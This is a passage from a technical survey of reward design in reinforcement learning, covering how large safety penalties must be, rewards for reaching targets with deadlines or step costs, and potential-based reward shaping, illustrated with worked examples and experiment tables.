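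The result also holds for failures from which the system can recover, but the threshold is higher. The limit on the time to failure always holds in a finite deterministic system, but smooth models of continuous motion can violate it. In a standard model of walking, for example, an unavoidable fall can take any number of steps. Massiani and colleagues consider the model unrealistic on this point, because evidence from simulations, robots and people suggests that a walker who can avoid falling can stop within two steps.

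For systems that move in discrete steps, a sufficient threshold is

p* = [R_out(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (R_exit − R_in)/γ − V_in] / γᵀ.

R_out is the largest reward for a step taken outside the kernel, R_exit is the largest for a step that starts or ends outside it, and R_in is the smallest for a step that stays inside. V_in is the lowest value of any state in the kernel under the best safe controller. The whole expression is divided by γᵀ because the penalty comes at the end of a run that can no longer avoid failure, and the agent discounts it. If leaving the kernel gives an immediate reward of 1, staying gives none and failure follows m steps later, the penalty must exceed 1/γᵐ. With γ at 0.9, this threshold is 2.9 for a delay of 10 steps, 194 for 50 and about 38,000 for 100. With γ at 0.99, a penalty of 2.8 is enough even for 100 steps. Massiani and colleagues therefore recommend penalising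 a run as early as possible once failure is unavoidable.

Raising γ can raise the threshold as well as lower it. In one of their examples, a robot on a shelf earns −1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, but +1 per unit of time while falling off the near edge. Crossing the shelf takes five units of time, and the fall takes one. Their formula gives a threshold of 8.3 when γ is 0.1 per unit of time, 4.2 at 0.5 and 5.4 at 0.9. When γ is low, the penalty at the end of the fall is heavily discounted. When γ is high, the agent gives more weight to the negative reward from the whole crossing.

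Other parts of the reward also affect the threshold. Massiani and colleagues compute it for a simplified satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, with γ at 0.6. If the only reward is 1 for being at rest in the right orbit, any positive penalty is enough. If the satellite gets 1 for being near the right height at any speed, the penalty must be 111, because the satellite can collect rewards on its way to failure. If the reward instead penalises high speeds and thruster use, the penalty must be 136, because safe manoeuvres now reduce the reward. In general, positive rewards inside the viability kernel and negative rewards outside it cannot raise the threshold, but positive rewards outside and negative rewards inside can. A shaping term that guides the agent towards the target can therefore make an existing penalty too small.

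### Using the time to failure

Thomas and colleagues also consider deterministic systems, but they charge an amount C at every step after a failure, forever. If an unsafe action always leads to failure within H steps, it is enough that

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

An agent that takes an unsafe action can earn at most r_max for H steps and −C from then on, while an agent that stays safe earns at least r_min at every step. The inequality ensures that the safe agent's total is larger. H must count the steps from the unsafe action. Thomas and colleagues count from the irrecoverable state it leads to, one step later, which makes their published bound slightly too low. In the three-state example with γ at 0.9, their bound gives a penalty of about 0.11, but at that penalty leaving the first state still has a higher value than staying. Counting from the action gives 0.235, which is exactly the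 threshold.

The table compares the bounds for this example, each converted to a one-time penalty. The rewards are 1 for using the untrusted controller, 0 for using the backup and 0 in the unsafe state.

| Bound | What the designer must know | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Exact threshold | The whole system | 2.35 |
| Thomas and colleagues, counting from the action | Range of rewards, time to failure | 2.35 |
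| Massiani and colleagues | Time to failure, rewards inside and outside the kernel, lowest safe value | 3.35 |
| Miller and colleagues | Number of states, largest reward | 13.7 |

A short time to failure keeps the penalty modest. In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues set γ to 0.99 and H to 10. For rewards between 0 and 1, this gives a penalty of 0.106 per step, equivalent to a single penalty of 10.6. Their algorithm updates C when a new highest or lowest reward occurs. It also learns a model of the system and simulates up to ten steps ahead, so the agent can encounter some failures in simulation before they happen in the environment. On four simulated robots that had to move without falling or hitting their heads, the algorithm achieved rewards comparable to those of several other safe-learning methods, with far fewer violations.

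### Learning the penalty during training

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, look for a penalty that does not depend on the task. They consider episodes that end at a target or an unsafe state, with no discounting, and call a policy safe if it makes the probability of ending in an unsafe state as small as possible. This definition still makes sense when some risk is unavoidable. For task rewards between R_min and R_max, their "Minmax penalty" replaces the reward in unsafe states with the lower of R_min and

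(R_min − R_max) × D/C.

The diameter D is the longest expected time to the end of an episode, over all starting states and all policies that are sure to end it. The controllability C measures how much the choice of policy affects the probability of ending safely. Each pair of policies has a state where this probability differs most between them, and C is the smallest such difference over all pairs.

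In the two-route example, D is 4 and C is 0.1, so for rewards between 0 and 1 the formula gives a penalty of 40, but any penalty above 9 is enough. In the worst case, the reward function gives 1 for reaching the target by the short route and nothing on the long one. The short route is then worth 0.9 − 0.1P, which is negative when P exceeds 9. The 2023 paper presents the Minmax formula as the exact threshold, which this example contradicts. The formula is also undefined if the agent has a second route as safe as the long one, because C is then zero. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) revise the result in a poster also titled *ROSARL*. There, D and C give only upper and lower bounds on the smallest sufficient penalty. Estimating that penalty accurately is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient general method.

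In practice, the agent estimates the penalty while it learns. It records the lowest and highest rewards it has seen and the lowest and highest values it has estimated for any state. When it enters an unsafe state, it receives the lowest estimated value minus the highest, or the lowest reward if that is lower. This assumes that C is 1, as in a deterministic system. Nangue Tasse and colleagues expect that in a random system, repeated failures will lower the value estimates and so increase the penalty.

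But the penalty may stop growing too soon. In the two-route example, the true values of the states lie between 0 and 1, and if the estimates do too, the penalty never exceeds 1. The theory assumes no discounting, and in that case a penalty of 1 is enough. With γ at 0.9, the penalty would have to reach 1.71, so the agent keeps taking the short route.

The 2023 experiments were more encouraging. Nangue Tasse and colleagues compared a learned penalty with fixed penalties between 0 and 5 in a grid with a lava square, where a random move replaced the agent's choice 25% of the time. Small fixed penalties gave unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning, while the learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. When they made random moves more frequent, the agent learned a larger penalty and chose longer, safer paths.

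They also trained a simulated robot to reach goals among hazards, ending the episode at any collision. An ordinary learning algorithm and two methods with explicit constraints earned high rewards but collided fairly often, even with the permitted cost set to zero. Adding the learned penalty to the ordinary algorithm greatly reduced the failure rate but also lowered rewards somewhat. Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026), in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, simplify the rule further by setting the penalty to the difference between the highest and lowest estimated values. This adds no settings to tune, and they again report safe policies in complex continuous control tasks.

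### Why no single penalty works for every system

The results on penalties do not contradict the impossibility theorem of Alur and colleagues, because they choose the penalty after fixing the system. Suppose the short route leads to the pit with probability ε instead of 0.1. The long route is better when

P > 0.271/ε − 1.

The threshold penalty is 1.71 for ε = 0.1, 270 for ε = 0.001 and about 271,000 for ε = 0.000001. For any fixed penalty, the agent takes the short route if ε is small enough, even though the long route is perfectly safe.

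A designer who can rule out very small risks can calculate a sufficient penalty. *The Oversight Game* (2025) does so for an AI agent and a human overseer who share an objective. Consulting the human and providing oversight have a combined cost of c. If every unsafe policy takes an unsafe action with probability at least η, a penalty above c/((1 − γ)η) ensures that every optimal joint policy is safe. Like the bound of Miller and colleagues for random systems, this one grows without limit as the smallest possible risk approaches zero.

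If no policy is perfectly safe, there may be no sufficient penalty. Suppose one action leads to immediate failure or permanent safety, each with probability one half, and another leads to certain failure 20 steps later. The first action is more likely to keep the agent safe, but with γ at 0.9 its expected discounted penalty is 0.5P, compared with 0.12P for the second. The agent therefore prefers certain failure, and increasing P strengthens this preference. Massiani and colleagues expect their theorem to extend to noisy systems that some controller can keep safe despite the noise, but they expect penalties to do harm where no controller can.

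### How the size of a penalty affects learning

The theorems concern exactly optimal policies, so they put no upper limit on the penalty. During training, though, the agent tries unsafe actions, and a large penalty makes its returns vary more. Suppose the two-route example has a second safe route of five steps, worth 0.656, and the agent judges policies by their average return over whole episodes. It compares the short route with the four-step route by trying each separately. When it compares the two safe routes, it still takes the short route in 1% of episodes to explore. The table shows how many episodes the agent must average before the typical error in that average is as small as the difference it is trying to detect.

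| Penalty | Short route against four-step route | Four-step route against five-step route |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 960 | 2 |
| 10 | 16 | 22 |
| 188 | 9 | 6,700 |

With a penalty just above the threshold, the short route is only slightly worse than the long one, so the agent is slow to learn that the long one is better. With a penalty of 188, it quickly learns to avoid the pit, but an occasional fall makes the small difference between the safe routes hard to detect. A penalty of 10 works well for both comparisons.

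When a neural network estimates the values, its errors can also exceed the difference between the safe routes. If the values range from −188 to 1, an error of 0.1% of that range is about 0.19, more than twice that difference. Massiani and colleagues warn that very large penalties can cause poor exploration and numerical trouble, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice. They leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety when a neural network represents the controller. *CSPO* (2026) warns that large penalties can make gradient estimates noisier and policies too cautious. In extreme cases the agent may stop acting at all, a problem that explicit constraints address differently.

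*CSPO* also points out that a finite penalty is exact only for certain penalty functions. Suppose the penalty is ρ times the square of the probability of falling into the pit, instead of a fixed penalty for each fall. For any ρ above 8.55, the best mixed policy then takes the short route with probability 8.55/ρ. That probability is still about 9% when ρ is 100, and no finite ρ brings it to zero, because squaring a very small risk makes the penalty negligible.

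Randomness in the policy has a similar effect. Many learning algorithms add a bonus for randomness, called entropy regularisation. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) find that no finite penalty makes the best policy under such a bonus perfectly safe, because that policy gives every action some probability. They prove that in finite deterministic systems, a large enough penalty makes the probability of each unsafe action as small as desired. Above a finite threshold, the most likely action in each state is also safe, so a designer can deploy a policy that always takes that action.

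The penalty must grow with the temperature. In a state with one safe and one unsafe action, the unsafe action's value must be lower than the safe action's by about 6.9 times the temperature for the agent to choose it with probability one in a thousand, and by about 13.8 times for one in a million. Even at one in a million, an agent that keeps meeting such states will almost surely fail eventually, like the agent on the ledge earlier.

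Once the penalty is high enough, entropy regularisation tends to keep the agent away from danger, because the agent cannot vary its behaviour much in states with few safe actions and so avoids them. In the 2025 experiments, a pendulum received more reward for leaning towards an angle at which it could not stay up, and a penalty of 90 for falling past horizontal. Training at higher temperatures made it stand closer to upright and withstand stronger disturbances. A hopping robot with a penalty of 500 for unhealthy positions also became more robust, but it moved more slowly, and some high-temperature training produced a robot that stood still.

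Recent work still relies partly on trial and error to choose the penalty. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains two comparison agents that differ only in their penalty for leaving the safe set (1 or 1,000). In the quadrotor task, both agents start from a controller that can already follow the planned path, to avoid poor exploration early in training.

*Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) tests an agent that should visit many different states without falling into holes. According to the paper's theory, the penalty weight should grow as the permitted error shrinks. In the experiments, the scale of the cost mattered more. A lower cost per hole required a higher weight because the agent responds to the product of the two.

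### Switching between controllers

Miller and colleagues tested their formula in 2023 on simulated vehicles that follow a leader without colliding. The five scenarios were cruise control on a straight road, a vehicle that can steer, the same vehicle with an obstacle, an aircraft flying among obstacles, and a group of four followers. The switch was a neural network that earned a reward of 1 each time it used the untrusted controller.

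Because these systems have continuous states, Miller and colleagues replaced n in the formula with the maximum length of an episode, which was 150 steps for cruise control and 400 for the others. With γ at 0.995, this gives penalties of about 420 and 1,490. They trained each network for 20 rounds of 200,000 steps, tested it after each round, and kept the best-performing safe version. The safety of the final networks therefore comes from this selection as well as the penalty.

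The networks were compared with a switch that computes which states the untrusted controller could reach and hands over to the backup controller if any are unsafe. Neither method violated safety in 100 trials with random conditions, but the two differed widely in how often they used the untrusted controller.

| Scenario | Learned switch | Reachability switch |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 65.3% | 19.5% |
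| Steering vehicle | 56.6% | 7.4% |
| Steering vehicle with obstacle | 52.5% | 77.9% |
| Aircraft | 89.0% | 48.1% |
| Four followers | 46.8% | 53.8% |

The learned switch again stayed safe in separate tests of the single-follower scenarios, each run from three starting conditions, two of which the network had not seen in training. The reachability switch violated safety once in cruise control, and a simulation-based version that needs less computation did so twice. With four followers, the learned switch took 6 milliseconds per decision instead of 876.

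In the scenarios with the obstacle and the four followers, the learned switch was safe but not optimal, because the reachability switch used the untrusted controller more and was also safe in the trials. Miller and colleagues think better training and models could help. In the same two scenarios, rewarding the network for staying in position behind the leader instead led to nearly the same use of the untrusted controller, so they concluded that the safety requirement almost entirely determined what the network learned. The penalty of 1,490 against a reward of 1 per step may have contributed, but they did not test smaller penalties.

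## Rewards for reaching a target

*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why reachability ("eventually") is harder to enforce than safety ("always") while a system runs. First, a safety violation happens on a definite step, and the reward for that step can include a penalty, but a run that never reaches its target has no step at which to penalize the failure. Second, a designer can enforce safety by listing the permitted actions in each state and letting the agent choose among them. No such list is enough for reachability, because the agent may be free to delay on any given step but must not delay forever.

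If the agent only has to reach the target, some stationary deterministic policy maximises its probability of doing so. Such a policy may not be enough when the agent must also maximise another reward.

### When no policy is best

Suppose an agent starts in a room that pays 1 for every step it stays there. It can leave for the target whenever it likes, but leaving pays nothing and ends the episode. With γ at 0.9, an agent that leaves after k steps earns

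1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9ᵏ⁻¹ = 10(1 − 0.9ᵏ).

| Steps before leaving | Total earned |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 6.51 |
| 22 | 9.02 |
| 44 | 9.90 |
| 66 | 9.99 |

The total approaches 10 as the agent stays longer, but only an agent that stays forever earns 10, and that agent never reaches the target. Leaving one step later always earns more, so no policy is best among those that are certain to reach the target.

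This cannot happen with safety. If a series of safe runs follows another run for longer and longer before departing from it, that other run must also be safe, because any unsafe state in it would appear in the later runs. Its discounted return is the limit of theirs, so in a finite deterministic system some safe run always attains the best return among safe runs. By contrast, runs that reach the target later and later approach a run that never reaches it.

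A bonus B for reaching the target doesn't solve the problem. Leaving after k steps is then worth 10 + 0.9ᵏ(B − 10). If B is above 10, the agent leaves at once and earns nothing in the room. If B is below 10, it never leaves, and if B is exactly 10, all choices are equally good. More generally, a reward that depends only on the current state and action always has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic, and the only such policies in this example are to leave at once and to stay forever.

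Miller and colleagues end their paper on safety penalties with a similar example. From a start state, the agent moves either to a reward state, which gives a reward of 1, or to the target, which gives none, and then returns to the start. Each visit to the target forgoes only one reward, but among the policies that visit it, none is best, because delaying the visit by another round always increases the total. With γ at 0.9, an agent that never visits the target earns 4.74. A visit in place of the first reward lowers this total by 0.9, while a visit after ten rewards lowers it by only 0.11. (The paper gives the limiting total as 1/(1 − γ), but a reward on every second step adds up to γ/(1 − γ²).) Zeitler and colleagues use the same three states, except that the agent cannot leave the target, as in the room example.

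The designer therefore has to settle for a policy that is nearly the best. Zeitler and colleagues prove that one always exists if some policy is certain to satisfy the specification. The agent first follows the policy that earns the most reward while avoiding any state from which success is no longer certain. After k steps it switches to a policy that is certain to reach the target. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, the switch loses at most r_max γᵏ/(1 − γ), so the result is within ε of the best possible total when

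r_max γᵏ/(1 − γ) ≤ ε.

The published proof reverses this inequality. In the room, k = 44 is enough for an ε of 0.1, and k = 66 is enough for 0.01. When the designer knows the whole process, an algorithm can compute such a policy in polynomial time, and the result extends to every ω-regular specification.

A policy without memory can do equally well if it makes random choices. In the room, an agent that leaves with probability 0.00098 on each step earns the same 9.90 as one that leaves after 44 steps, and it is also certain to leave eventually. But it stays for about 1,000 steps on average, which the discounted total hardly reflects.

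Anand and colleagues use randomness in this way to correct a policy after training. While the system runs, their method raises the probabilities of actions that make progress towards the target. Using it requires knowing which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. A small enough adjustment keeps the reward as close as desired to that of the uncorrected policy, provided the agent can travel between any two states from which it can ensure success. Miller and colleagues' example meets this condition, but Zeitler and colleagues' example doesn't, because the agent in it cannot leave the target.

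A single visit to a target that the agent can leave does not lower its average reward, since one missing reward does not change the long-run mean. But if the agent must keep returning to the target, it can raise its average by making its visits ever rarer, which takes unlimited memory. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) proves that, for a class of specifications that includes both "eventually" and "again and again", policies with finite memory can satisfy the specification and come within any ε of the best average reward.

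### A step counter, a deadline and a penalty

To switch after k steps, the agent needs a count of the steps so far, so Zeitler and colleagues add a step counter to the state. They also set a deadline and penalize the agent if it has not reached the target by then.

Suppose the agent in the room has 45 steps to reach the target and, if it fails, receives a penalty of 10/0.9⁴⁵, or about 1,146, on the following step. After discounting, this penalty is worth exactly 10, which cancels everything the agent could have earned by staying. The best policy is then to stay for 44 steps and leave on the 45th, for a total of 9.90. Including the counter in the state makes it possible for a reward to produce this behaviour.

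In a random system, even a good policy may be unlucky and miss the deadline, while a bad one may miss it only rarely. Zeitler and colleagues separate the two by considering only policies that ignore the counter after step k. Such a policy behaves in the same way from then on, so one of two things is true of it:

- If it does not satisfy the specification with certainty, it has at least some fixed probability of soon getting stuck where its own choices never lead to the target. It then pays the penalty.
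- If it does satisfy the specification with certainty, it has at least some fixed probability of success in every block of n steps, where n is the number of states. Its chance of missing the deadline shrinks exponentially as the number of blocks grows.

The designer first makes the penalty large enough that, for an unsatisfactory policy, the expected penalty outweighs all possible rewards, and then sets the deadline late enough that the expected penalty for a satisfactory policy is negligible. For example, let γ be 0.9, let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let the process have six states. Suppose an unsatisfactory policy misses the deadline with probability at least 0.1, and a satisfactory one has at least an even chance of reaching the target in each block of six steps. For an ε of 0.1, the designer can let the agent collect reward for 51 steps, allow 11 blocks after that, and set the discounted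 penalty at 101. An unsatisfactory policy then has a value below −0.05, and a satisfactory one loses less than 0.05 in expected penalty. But the deadline is at step 117, so the penalty before discounting is 101/0.9¹¹⁷, or about 23 million.

This reward is also certifying, which means that some policy satisfies the specification with certainty if the best value is above a threshold (about −0.05 in this example), and none does if it is below.

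When the agent must visit a target again and again, no single visit is enough. Zeitler and colleagues therefore give each visit after a certain step a small probability of moving the agent to a success state. The agent avoids the penalty if it reaches that state before the deadline. It will almost surely reach the state eventually if it keeps visiting the target, but has no further chance once it stops.

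### What the deadline changes

Adding a deadline turns a reachability specification into a safety specification. When the process includes a step counter, the agent must never enter a state in which the deadline has passed and it has not reached the target. Any failure then happens at a definite step, and a best policy exists, as it does for other safety specifications.

The deadline makes the specification stricter, because a run that reaches the target one step late now counts as a failure. The difference is greatest when the arrival time is random. An agent that keeps going round the loop described earlier is certain to reach the target eventually, but it has some chance of missing any deadline, however late. If the specification requires the agent to reach the target with certainty, adding a deadline can therefore make a feasible task impossible.

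The deadline also encourages the agent to delay, which leaves less room for error. Suppose each attempt to leave the room earns no reward and fails one time in ten, in which case the agent can try again. With the same deadline and penalty as before, the agent's value is 8.90 if it first tries on the last permitted step, 9.87 if it starts two steps earlier, and 9.866 if it starts three steps earlier. Starting two steps earlier is best, so the agent accepts a 1-in-1,000 chance of missing the deadline, although starting sooner would make that chance far smaller. A penalty just large enough to cancel the possible rewards deters the agent from certain failure, but not from a small risk of failure that earns slightly more.

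### Experiments with aircraft and a satellite

In 2024 Zeitler and colleagues tested a simpler form of this reward on three aircraft tasks and a satellite task. In the aircraft tasks, a neural network again switches between two controllers and earns 1 for each use of the untrusted one, as in the experiments of Miller and colleagues. The tasks add a target:

- *One follower:* an aircraft must stay more than 100 units from a leader and reach a region 400 units behind it and 100 to its left.
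- *Obstacles:* the aircraft must also get past two obstacles before it reaches its region.
- *Two followers:* both aircraft must keep entering the same region without coming too close to each other or to the leader.

The untrusted controller does not complete these tasks on its own, so the network must give up some reward. The observations include the elapsed time. In the task with two followers, the lottery takes place each time both aircraft have entered the region since the previous lottery.

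An agent that violates safety or misses a deadline receives the penalty that Miller and colleagues used in their experiments, which is again about 1,490 for episodes of up to 400 steps. Unlike the penalty in Zeitler and colleagues' theorem, it does not account for policies that fail only rarely.

Zeitler and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, proximal policy optimisation and soft actor-critic, with the full set of penalties. They compared these with constrained policy optimisation, which receives the original reward and a separate cost of 1 for a violation. The baseline was proximal policy optimisation with a penalty for safety violations only. The table gives the percentage of steps on which each policy used the untrusted controller, and then the percentage of episodes in which the policy satisfied the whole specification.

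| Method | One follower | Obstacles | Two followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, safety penalty only | 78.4 / 2 | 94.3 / 20 | 99.2 / 0 |
| Proximal policy optimisation, all penalties | 53.1 / 100 | 89.2 / 100 | 59.4 / 100 |
| Soft actor-critic, all penalties | 48.7 / 100 | 92.8 / 100 | 100 / 0 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 40.5 / 100 | 24.3 / 0 | 22.6 / 12 |

Zeitler and colleagues selected the best policies from training. For the baseline, they chose the policy with the highest reward. For the others, they chose the one with the highest success rate and used reward to break ties.

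Only proximal policy optimisation with all penalties succeeded in every task. The accompanying loss of reward ranged from about 5 percentage points with obstacles to 40 with two followers. With obstacles, soft actor-critic was just as successful and earned slightly more reward.

With two followers, soft actor-critic never sent the aircraft towards the region. The penalty was large enough. After discounting, using the untrusted controller for all 400 steps earns about 173, and the penalty subtracts 200, so this policy has a negative value and any successful policy is better. But an agent that never succeeds during training receives the same penalty in every episode, so it cannot learn from the penalty which changes would help and can only learn to collect more of the original reward. Zeitler and colleagues note that this agent settled on its policy very early and may not have explored enough.

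The comparison with constrained policy optimisation is less conclusive. That method had about 2 million training steps instead of 8 million, because it needs more computation. Its results had levelled off in two tasks, and in the third its reward had stopped rising, so more training might not have helped. Unlike the other methods, it also tries to limit violations during training. The permitted cost raises a more serious doubt. The paper lists it as 1, which allows a violation in every episode if a violation adds 1 only once per episode. With two followers, the method learned to send both aircraft into the region together, which sometimes succeeded and otherwise broke the safety rule.

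In the satellite task, the agent must move to within a distance δ of a target orbit in at most 80 steps. The reward on each step is minus the amount of thrust the agent chooses. Random thrusts almost never lead to the target orbit, so a fixed penalty for missing it would give the agent nothing to learn from. Zeitler and colleagues therefore multiply the penalty by d/δ, where d is the final distance from the target orbit. The penalty is then smaller for nearer misses, but never below its original value, because d is at least δ whenever the agent misses.

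Later theory supports this choice. *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (2026) analyses an agent that learns to stop at a target and receives appreciable reward only near it. Under typical assumptions, learning time grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in which the agent must be accurate, while the number of time steps has little effect. A small target therefore slows such an agent's learning more than a reward that comes only at the end.

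The satellite learned to reach its orbit, but the best policy used 57% more energy than the theoretical optimum. When the satellite also had to stay more than five units from another satellite on the way, the best policy used only 37% more. The harder task should not have had the better result, and Zeitler and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to large variation during training. They suggest that the penalty may also have been so large compared with the reward lost by using thrust that the agent had little incentive to save fuel.

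### Costs per step

Designers who don't want to set a deadline often penalize the agent for every step before it reaches the target. In the room, the agent stays forever if the penalty is below 1 and leaves at once if it is above 1, as with the bonus. In other environments, a penalty can lead the agent to prefer failure.

Suppose the agent in the two-route example can also jump straight into the pit. The only reward is now −1 per step until the episode ends. The long route takes four steps and has a discounted return of −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) = −3.439. Jumping into the pit takes one step and has a return of −1.

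| Choice | Satisfaction probability | Value if target or pit ends the episode | Value if only the target ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump into the pit | 0 | −1 | −10 |
| Short route | 0.9 | −1 | −1.9 |
| Long route | 1 | −3.439 | −3.439 |

If the pit ends the episode, the agent prefers jumping into it, which always fails, to taking the long route, which always succeeds, because failing stops the per-step penalty. It is also indifferent between the jump and the short route, although the short route usually reaches the target. Restoring the reward of 1 for entering the target makes the short route the best choice (−0.1), but the jump (−1) is still better than the long route (−2.71). If the short route were closed, the agent would jump into the pit whenever the penalty exceeded about 0.30 per step.

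The last column shows the values when the agent must stay in the pit and is penalized at every step. The jump is now the worst choice, but the agent still prefers the short route to the long one. This reward ranks all policies exactly as the original target reward did. A run that reaches the target on its T-th step receives a total penalty of (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), so with γ at 0.9 every policy's new value is nine times its old value, minus 10. The long route still becomes the better choice when γ exceeds about 0.9655. Because the step penalty gives the agent the same preferences as a discounted reward at the target, the impossibility theorem applies to it as well.

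Two rewards with the same optimal policies can differ in how easy they are to learn from. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared two kinds of reward on robot tasks. One gave −1 per step until the robot reached the goal, which ended the episode. The other kind, dense rewards, gave graded feedback throughout the task. The −1 reward led to better policies, which could outperform the others even when scored by the dense rewards' own measures. How often the untrained policy reached the goal by chance was a good early sign of whether learning would succeed. When an untrained policy almost never reaches the goal, designers add bonuses for progress, some of which leave the optimal policy unchanged.

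Another option is to replace the sum of costs with a direct measure of whether a run reaches the target safely. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared the two approaches. In a task with a point moving in a plane, it tested summed costs with two rules for ending a training run. It attributes the problems it found to the costs being only proxies for the specification, which the direct measure encodes exactly.

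### Postponing the target forever

With a direct measure and no discounting, the agent neither gains nor loses by waiting. Unlike in the room, best policies exist here, but the values do not distinguish them from a policy that never reaches the target.

The two-state example from *Value Functions for Temporal Logic*, in which staying has the same value as moving to the target, is a case of this. Both values are correct, since each gives the best outcome still available after the action, but an agent that keeps staying never reaches the target.

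The paper's remedy is to find the shortest time in which the agent can still achieve the best outcome. Suppose the agent on the long route can wait in any state. Without a deadline, waiting and moving both have value 1 throughout. The agent needs four steps to reach the target from the start. If it sets a timer to 4 and waits, it has only three steps left, so waiting has value 0. Moving still has value 1, and the same comparison at each later step keeps the agent moving until it arrives.

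The resulting policy has memory, because its choice depends on the time remaining as well as the state. The agent can work out that time from the history of the run. For a simple reach-avoid task, the paper proves that a policy without memory is also optimal. In each state, the agent acts as if it had just set the timer to the shortest sufficient time. To compute this policy, the designer can find the best value for a limit of zero steps, then one, then two, and so on, and store for each state the best action at the first limit where the value reaches its final level.

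More complex tasks need more memory. If the agent must reach one target and then another, it has to remember whether it has reached the first. If it must visit several targets repeatedly, the policy cycles through them in a fixed order, so the agent always has a next target to reach in the shortest time.

These results concern systems without randomness. In the loop example, no time limit guarantees success, so there is no shortest sufficient time. A finite random system needs a slightly different rule. The agent picks a highest-valued action that can bring it one step closer to the target along a path of highest-valued actions. Under this rule, the agent keeps going round the loop instead of waiting at the start.

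Another solution is to break the ties by discounting the measure of success. Li, Gong and Herbert (2025) do this in *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* for continuous-time systems with a worst-case disturbance. They measure how far the system is inside the target, as a negative number, and how close it has come to breaking a constraint. Discounting shrinks both numbers towards zero over time, so arriving sooner gives a more negative score. The discount factor is positive and doesn't change a number's sign, so at any discount rate the value is negative exactly when the system can reach the target safely.

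This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because Li and colleagues ask whether success is possible in the worst case, not how probable it is. In the two-route example, the worst case on the short route is the pit, so only the long route gets a negative value. This would be true even if the short route led to the pit only once in a million runs. Li and colleagues prefer discounting to a deadline partly for computational reasons. With a deadline, the update rule changes with the time remaining and the calculation must start from the right initial values, whereas with discounting it converges from any starting point.

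Delay can also defeat a filter that corrects another controller's actions. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* describes a filter that overrides an action only if the specification could no longer be satisfied afterwards. This is enough for safety, but for reachability the controller may delay forever without triggering the filter. The paper proves that the filter guarantees the specification if every reachability requirement has a deadline, because further delay would eventually make success impossible.

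The paper demonstrates the filter on a small drone that has to get to a worksite past obstacles and doors. The drone did not complete the task with no filter or with a filter for safety alone, but it satisfied the whole specification when the filter covered all of it. Under that specification, the drone had to reach the worksite within 50 time units. The specification also included requirements without a deadline, which the guarantee for deadlines does not cover.

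## Potential-based shaping and what it leaves unchanged

A bonus for progress can keep an agent from ever reaching its target. Suppose an agent in a corridor earns 1 for entering the target, and the designer adds 0.1 for each step nearer to it. Stepping back costs nothing. With γ at 0.99, an agent that steps forward and back forever collects the bonus on every other step, which is worth

0.1 + 0.1γ² + 0.1γ⁴ + … = 0.1/(1 − γ²) ≈ 5.0.

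Next to the target, the agent can earn 1.1 by entering, or about 4.97 by stepping back and pacing. Under the best policy, the agent therefore walks up to the target but never enters it. The designer would have to cut the bonus to about 0.02 before entering became the better choice.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and drive it to a goal. Their first reward function paid for progress towards the goal and had no penalty for moving in the opposite direction. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing while heading away.

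A lecture by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, simplifies the bicycle example to a few positions in a row, with a reward of −1 per step, 100 at the goal and no discounting. Adding a bonus of 3 for each forward step makes a step forward and back worth 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent can gain unlimited reward by repeating the pair. Also subtracting 3 for each backward step makes the pair worth 2 − 4 = −2, the same as under the original reward.

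### The policy-invariance theorem

The general form of this repair comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, that gives each state a number. On a step from state s to state s′, the agent receives its original reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The theorem states that the optimal policies for the new reward are exactly the optimal policies for the old one. To see why, add up the shaping terms along a run, discounting each as usual:

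[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) from the first step cancels −γΦ(s₁) from the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on. After T steps only two terms remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows. Shaping therefore changes the return of every run from s₀ by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does.

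Suppose the potential in the corridor is −0.1 times the distance to the target, and the agent starts four steps away. Shaping then adds about 0.10 to the reward for a step toward the target and subtracts about 0.10 for a step away. On the direct route, the discounted shaping terms add up to 0.4. An agent that paces forever between the first two positions also collects 0.4, because discounting makes each backward step count slightly less than the forward step before it. Only an agent that goes to the target also receives the target reward, which is 0.97 when discounted to the start.

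Under potential-based shaping, single steps in a loop may earn a positive shaping reward, but looping earns the agent no more than anything else it could do. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns that it is too strong to say a loop earns nothing.

Potential-based shaping shifts the value of every policy by the same constant, so it preserves the differences in value between policies as well as the best policy. As Klassen notes, a near-optimal policy stays near-optimal by the same margin. Consistent rewards also stay consistent, and order-matching rewards stay order-matching. A certifying reward still certifies once the designer moves the threshold by Φ(s₀).

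### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also prove a converse. If a shaping term is not potential-based, it changes the optimal policy for some process and some original reward.

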